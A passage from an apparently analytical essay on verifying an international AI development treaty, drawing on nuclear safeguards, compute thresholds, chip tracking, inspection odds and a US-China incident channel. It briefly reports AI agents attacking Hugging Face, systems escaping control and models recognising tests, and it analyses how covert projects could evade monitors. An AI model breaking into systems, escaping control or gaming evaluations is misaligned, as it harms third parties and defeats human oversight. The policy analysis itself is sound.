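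Follow-up visits would remove most of the false accusations. If inspectors could enter all 109 buildings on the longer list, and the visits cleared 99 out of 100 innocent sites and confirmed nine out of ten guilty ones, they would find about eight real projects and wrongly accuse one innocent site. But they would have to enter about 100 innocent buildings to do it, and some of those would be military bases or company laboratories with legitimate secrets. A government that refused a visit might be hiding a forbidden project, or it might only be protecting itself from spies, as Iraq was.

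## What AI verification would have to detect and prevent

Any agreement will miss some violations, so it matters which ones inspectors try hardest to catch. Inspectors checking missile limits looked for cheating large enough to shift the balance between two arsenals. That standard is unsuitable for AI if a hidden project can end in catastrophe because its engineers lose control of the system.

| | Nuclear arms treaties | An AI agreement |
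|---|---|---|
| Violation that matters | Enough extra weapons to change the military balance | Enough computing to train a system that people could lose control of |
| Deadline for detection | While the other side can still offset the cheating | Before training ends or anyone copies the model |
| Main response | Strengthen one's own forces | Stop the project and take away its chips |
| Who must comply | The states that signed | Also other states, companies and private groups |
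| Checks on permitted activity | Count the weapons each side may keep | Also check how safely permitted projects work |

Someone who accepts only part of the argument would still want some of these changes. For example, if only very large projects are dangerous, inspectors can ignore small clusters of chips, but they still have to find large projects early and check the legal ones for safety.

### Setting the threshold

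The International Atomic Energy Agency offers another nuclear model besides the strategic arms treaties. It checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert material from civil sites to make a bomb. Its goals start from a "significant quantity", which its *Safeguards Glossary* defines as roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one nuclear explosive. The amount is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For uranium, it is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched and 75 kilograms if it is not. These amounts depend only on what the material can do, so they stay the same however many warheads other states have.

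The agency also aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity within one month if the material is fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, within three months if it is still in spent reactor fuel, and within a year if it is low-enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that inspectors assume the state has already built its secret workshops, tested the processes and made every other part of the bomb, and lacks only the material. The time allowed for detection should therefore roughly match the time needed to turn the material into bomb components.

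The agency does not always meet its own standard. It estimates that plutonium metal could become bomb components in seven to ten days, so a monthly check could come too late. Still, the standard is a better model for AI than the military balance. The AI equivalent would be to assume that a cheater already has the training code, the data and the best stolen methods, and lacks only the computing power.

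The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and allows smaller runs without permission. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

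The threshold for plutonium can remain at 8 kilograms for decades because the physics does not change, but a fixed limit in FLOP becomes looser every year as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples annually, after five years a run of 10^24 FLOP will produce what would have taken 2.4 × 10^26 at the start. To keep the same capability out of reach, the limit would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21, below the level at which the draft begins monitoring. The draft allows its members to change the thresholds, and its restrictions on research would slow efficiency gains, but a committee would have to keep lowering the limit based on forecasts that its members dispute.

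A limit may also fail to ensure safety even if it is perfectly enforced. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that inspectors could confirm that a model stayed below a set number of operations or a set test score without anyone knowing whether that made it safe.

### How long inspectors have

Inspectors have to act before the training run ends, and they have less time if the cheater has more chips. Counting 10^15 operations a second for each H100-equivalent, the time available is

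training time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × 10^15 FLOP per second)

A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about two years on 16 chips, 72 days on 160, a week on 1,600 and 17 hours on 16,000.

Suppose inspectors visit a known data centre at random times, once every 30 days on average, and governments need 14 days after a discovery to halt the work. To stop a forbidden run that lasts 72 days, inspectors must visit in its first 58 days. The chance of at least one visit in that time is 1 − e^(−58/30), or about 86 per cent. A run that lasts a week would end before governments could act, however often inspectors visited. Stopping it would require a faster response, or equipment that monitors the chips continuously and can switch them off.

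Verification would have to detect and stop a covert project by the end of training at the latest, because a system could escape while its developers are still testing it. Closing the original site achieves little once somebody has copied the finished model.

### Keeping chips away from a cheater

The formula for training time also shows why limiting a cheater's access to chips matters more than punishing the cheater afterwards. Halving the chips a cheater can obtain gives inspectors twice as long to detect the training, whether or not the cheater fears sanctions.

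The MIRI draft is meant to keep chips away from covert projects. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use and inspections. The coalition would track new chips from the factory, which is practical because so few companies make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At those sites, inspectors would at first need constant physical access to determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant features built into the chips might later replace some of these inspections.

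Sixteen chips would take two years to reach the banned level of training, so the chip limit and the training limit currently match fairly well. They would not if many small clusters could train a model together over the internet. A hundred legal clusters, with 1,600 chips between them, could finish the same run in about a week. This is one reason MIRI's researchers want to restrict work on decentralised training as well as on more capable models.

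Experiments need even less computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Researchers could therefore do much of the forbidden work on a cluster that the draft allows anyone to own. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a covert team would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas work at that scale.

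### Six ways to check the same claim

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work on AI chips is what its owners claim, that declared models pass the tests the rules require, that known data centres are not doing undeclared work, and that there are no secret data centres elsewhere.

The paper proposes six largely independent layers of evidence for these jobs. One consists of security features inside the chips, which could log what the chips do. Two use separate devices. Network taps would copy data passing between chips so that a trusted computer could compare it with the declared work, and sensors would measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and ordinary spying.

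A data centre would report every job its chips ran in a month. Inspectors would rerun a small sample of those jobs on their own secure computers to see whether the results match, then check that the reported jobs account for all the computing implied by the sensors' power readings. Any large gap would mean the chips did unreported work.

Measurement error would weaken AI verification, as it does nuclear inspections. A plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could lose track of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. If sensors at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents were accurate to within 5 per cent, the owner could hide the work of 5,000 chips within that error. Those chips would exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days.

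A verification regime is about as strong as the task it does worst. Baker and colleagues expect that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance alone, so a poor layer does little harm when another works. But a cheater needs only one task to go undone. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 per cent of cheating at known data centres and 50 per cent at hidden ones. The cheater will use a hidden one, so raising the first figure to 99 per cent would not improve the chance of catching them.

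Counting layers can also overstate how reliable verification is. If each of six independent layers had a 50 per cent chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. But taps and sensors only monitor the chips they are attached to, and chips hidden before the agreement began may lack the right security features. That leaves the three layers that depend on people, which are the whistleblower programme, interviews and spies. All three would miss the violation about 12 per cent of the time if they were independent. But a small and loyal team might defeat all three for the same reason, in which case the chance of missing the violation is closer to 50 per cent.

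The paper also covers only rules on the use of thousands of chips for several months. The MIRI draft bans a run that 1,600 chips could finish in a week, so the six layers could all work as intended and still miss some of what that draft forbids.

Until the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq worked on enriching uranium at sites it had not declared. After this was discovered, the agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access in the states that accept it. Inspectors checking a register of declared chips would need similar powers from the start.

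### States and people outside the agreement

Brazil did not have to sign a treaty limiting American and Soviet missiles, because it had no missiles that could upset the balance, but an AI accident could start anywhere that has the chips and the skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the rules elsewhere, they expect someone else to catch up within a couple of years.

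One proposal would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they join, and would sanction those that refuse. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council, which might make decisions quick but gives other governments little reason to trust the inspectors. Countries outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as India, Pakistan and Israel, built nuclear weapons despite pressure, so some states would probably resist pressure to join an AI agreement as well.

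Private groups need a different kind of checking. In a 2026 paper, Scher considers well-known companies that generally obey the law, and academics or small groups who might continue forbidden research out of conviction. Inspectors can visit the companies but would have to find the others, who sometimes reveal themselves by publishing results or organising events. Scher estimates that the number of people able to advance the frontier is probably in the tens of thousands. He guesses that making the research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. If AI systems learn to do most of the research, the small number of experts will no longer be much of an obstacle, and a secret project will need only chips and a capable model.

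### Safety inside permitted projects

Nuclear arms treaties mostly left each side to look after its own warheads. An AI agreement that permits any advanced development cannot leave safety to each side, because a legal project could also lose control of its system. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the problem was that the company had not applied many of its own controls to internal tests, which an inspector would not have discovered by counting its chips.

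The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests placing auditors inside AI organisations in the same way. The auditors could check that monitoring was switched on during internal tests, that an alarm stopped the test, and that staff did not ignore warnings for weeks. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that several countries already require AI developers by law to report on their own systems, but that these reports do not replace outside oversight.

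In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, on the site of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong wants outsiders to run tests that others can repeat. Dong also proposes tamper-evident records, not held by the developer alone, of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong says cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This could ease some of the fear of spying that makes states refuse inspections.

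Inspectors could confirm that a project follows agreed practices, but not that its system is safe. Scher notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. An agreement that permitted only systems proven to be controllable would therefore permit none of the most advanced ones. The MIRI draft avoids most of this difficulty by banning new frontier models. The ban would make the work that remains legal much less dangerous, but it would also make it much harder to get states to sign.

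### What exists and what is only a proposal

Scher's paper lists 28 ways of verifying restrictions on AI research. Eight are for finding covert projects, twelve for monitoring declared organisations, five for checking the use of declared chips, and three for keeping dangerous models, methods and data from spreading. He thinks the best methods would probably be whistleblowers and intelligence agencies for finding covert projects, and automated checks of code and of the use of AI models for monitoring declared organisations.

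He also sees special value in checking training runs on monitored chips for new methods. A covert team with a small cluster might invent a better technique and then want to use it in a large legal data centre. Inspectors who found an unfamiliar method in a legal training run would have a lead on a project they could not see directly.

| Method | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Spying, interviews and whistleblower rewards | In use for decades in other fields; uncertain against a small, loyal team |
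| Inspections at short notice that a state cannot refuse | The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for them, but nobody has ever used the right |
| Resident inspectors | In use at American nuclear power plants |
| Polygraph tests | In use at the CIA and the National Security Agency, but not proven reliable |
| Security features in chips | Some versions are common; using them to verify a treaty raises unsolved problems |
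| Automated review of code and of AI use | Companies run such tools for themselves; rival inspectors cannot yet confirm that a company runs them properly |
| Network taps and power sensors for AI data centres | Proposed; much of the equipment and analysis still needs development |

Inspectors have never used any of these methods to verify an international limit on AI, because no such limit exists. The methods that are ready to use rely on people, and their success is the hardest to estimate. Most of the methods that might produce precise results have not been built, and they work best on chips that inspectors already know about. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge.

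Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this matters. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by a large group from Oxford and other institutions, is fairly optimistic that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, though some would require major investment first. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) surveyed possible methods for three policy goals. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but expect that cheaters could get around the chip features and devices until research has made substantial progress.

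The United States and China could do some of the preparation together before they agree on any limits. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a report by Chinese, US-based and other researchers that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, is about turning broad aims into claims that somebody can check. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, with mechanisms that vary in maturity. It also considers how to develop verification tools that both countries would trust. Chinese officials would suspect that a device designed only by Americans, however good, was a listening device, so joint development may matter as much as the engineering.

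### When the cheater needs help

A state does not normally need its rival's help with hidden missiles, but it does need that help if its forbidden AI system is escaping, because it is likely to be among the first victims. The state may need other countries to disconnect infected computers, block the system's access to cloud services, or explain a fault that their engineers have already encountered.

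If an agreement only punishes cheaters, engineers on a covert AI project would be unable to warn others of a loss of control without exposing the project, just as the authorities in Sverdlovsk could not warn people about the anthrax leak without exposing the weapons programme.

Civil nuclear power has such arrangements. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states agreed to one convention on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and another that lets a country ask for assistance. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union had also promised to tell each other immediately about an accident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk a war. But those agreements covered activities that the states were openly allowed to carry out, and they did not specify what would happen to a government whose call for help revealed a treaty violation.

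Insiders may notice trouble before their government admits it, so they also need protection if they report it. Suppose that each person on a covert project has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of reporting it. The chance of at least one report within a year is about 63 per cent with 100 staff, but only 18 per cent with 20. If better protection raised each person's chance to 3 per cent, the chance for the team of 20 would rise to 46 per cent. These numbers are probably too high for small teams, because colleagues influence one another and a government would choose the most loyal people.

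Scher proposes secure, anonymous reporting channels, financial rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He models the rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. A covert weapons laboratory would pay no penalties, so the parties to an AI agreement would need a fund for rewards. Asylum would matter more than money, since an engineer who reports a state secret may face prison for treason. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping reports confidential and narrow in scope, which would make them less useful to foreign spy services and perhaps easier for governments to accept.

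Sharing safety research is the easiest way to help a covert team keep control of its system. The team can use published work on confining a system or detecting deception without identifying itself. But the same work sometimes makes AI more capable, or makes a nervous government confident enough to cheat. Methods for shutting down a runaway system seem safer to publish than methods for making a system more obedient, because only the obedience methods make a successful project more valuable.

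### The US-China incident channel

The channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 comes closest to a line for such calls. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that the White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and that Beijing's statement differed mainly in calling them AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

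Its most obvious use is to stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that a likely reason to call would be an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He said both governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would have to agree on what counts as serious. OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a government that depends on its companies for information could not have passed on a warning any sooner.

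Basic details of the US-China notification channel remained open before the November summit. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text defined an incident and who would sit at each end of the channel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has worked with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng on a dialogue in which the two countries can notify each other of AI threats, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In the week of the summit, Washington also tightened its controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, so the channel has to work between governments that are still trying to hold each other back.

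Earlier hotlines give some reason for doubt. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written before the September agreement by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided in 2001. A separate line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, far too slow for software that spreads in minutes.

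They recommend a voluntary channel that civilian agencies run and use regularly, not only in emergencies. It would cover loss of control, stolen models and unintended cross-border effects, and carry only technical facts. Neither side would use it to assign blame or to deal with clearly hostile acts by the other. This would come close to meeting the needs of a state that had secretly violated the treaty and lost control of an AI system, since the state could describe how the system behaves and how to block it without first admitting who built it.

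But neither their proposal nor the announced channel promises anything about what happens after a call. This hardly matters now, because neither country has agreed to limit its AI development, so an accident would not reveal a violation. It would matter a great deal under a treaty, which is a good reason to start using the channel now, while a call would cause only some embarrassment. IFP, an American think tank, recommends also using the dialogue to prepare verification measures. That work could include rules for a country that calls about a forbidden project.

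### Does leniency reward cheating?

The obvious objection is that a government will take more risks if it expects others to rescue it. The earlier calculation of when a government would cheat supports this. In that example, a government gained 10 from a successful project, lost 100 in an accident, and cheated if it put the chance of an accident below about 9 per cent. If outside help would halve the loss, that threshold would rise to about 17 per cent.

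More cheating may still be worth accepting if each accident becomes much less dangerous. In the first invented example, the residual risk was 1 per cent. If help halved the chance of catastrophe, that risk would fall to 0.5 per cent, and the chance of cheating would have to double from 20 per cent to 40 to cancel the benefit. If help only cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9, a rise in the chance of cheating from 20 per cent to about 22 would cancel it. The case for leniency therefore depends on how much outsiders could do once a system had escaped, which nobody knows.

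The terms of the help can reduce the temptation to cheat. A government that called for help could escape sanctions only if it shut the project down, surrendered its chips and let inspectors examine everything, so it would lose whatever it had hoped to gain. A government whose system seemed to be under control would never call, so it would still face the full penalty if inspectors found the project. Leniency on these terms makes an accident less damaging for the cheater, but it doesn't make a successful project more attractive.

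Other fields have tried both generous and strict forms of leniency for self-reporting. Competition authorities in the United States and the European Union spare the first cartel member to confess, even though its offence was deliberate. In American aviation, a pilot who promptly reports a mistake to a confidential system run by NASA can avoid a penalty, but not if the violation was intentional. A covert AI project is intentional, so the aviation rule would exclude the people the help is meant for. The cartel rule fits better, but it works partly because each member fears that another will confess first, whereas a government running a secret project alone has only its own staff to fear.

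A government could also abuse the arrangement by launching a deliberate cyberattack and then reporting it as an accident. Inspectors would have to examine the system and its records before anyone granted relief from sanctions, and they might not be able to tell whether the attack was deliberate. The helpers should therefore start containing the system at once and decide about sanctions later. A government that had cheated would then be sure of help but not of forgiveness, which might make some governments hesitate to call. Promising forgiveness in advance would bring earlier calls, but it would also protect a government that had lied.
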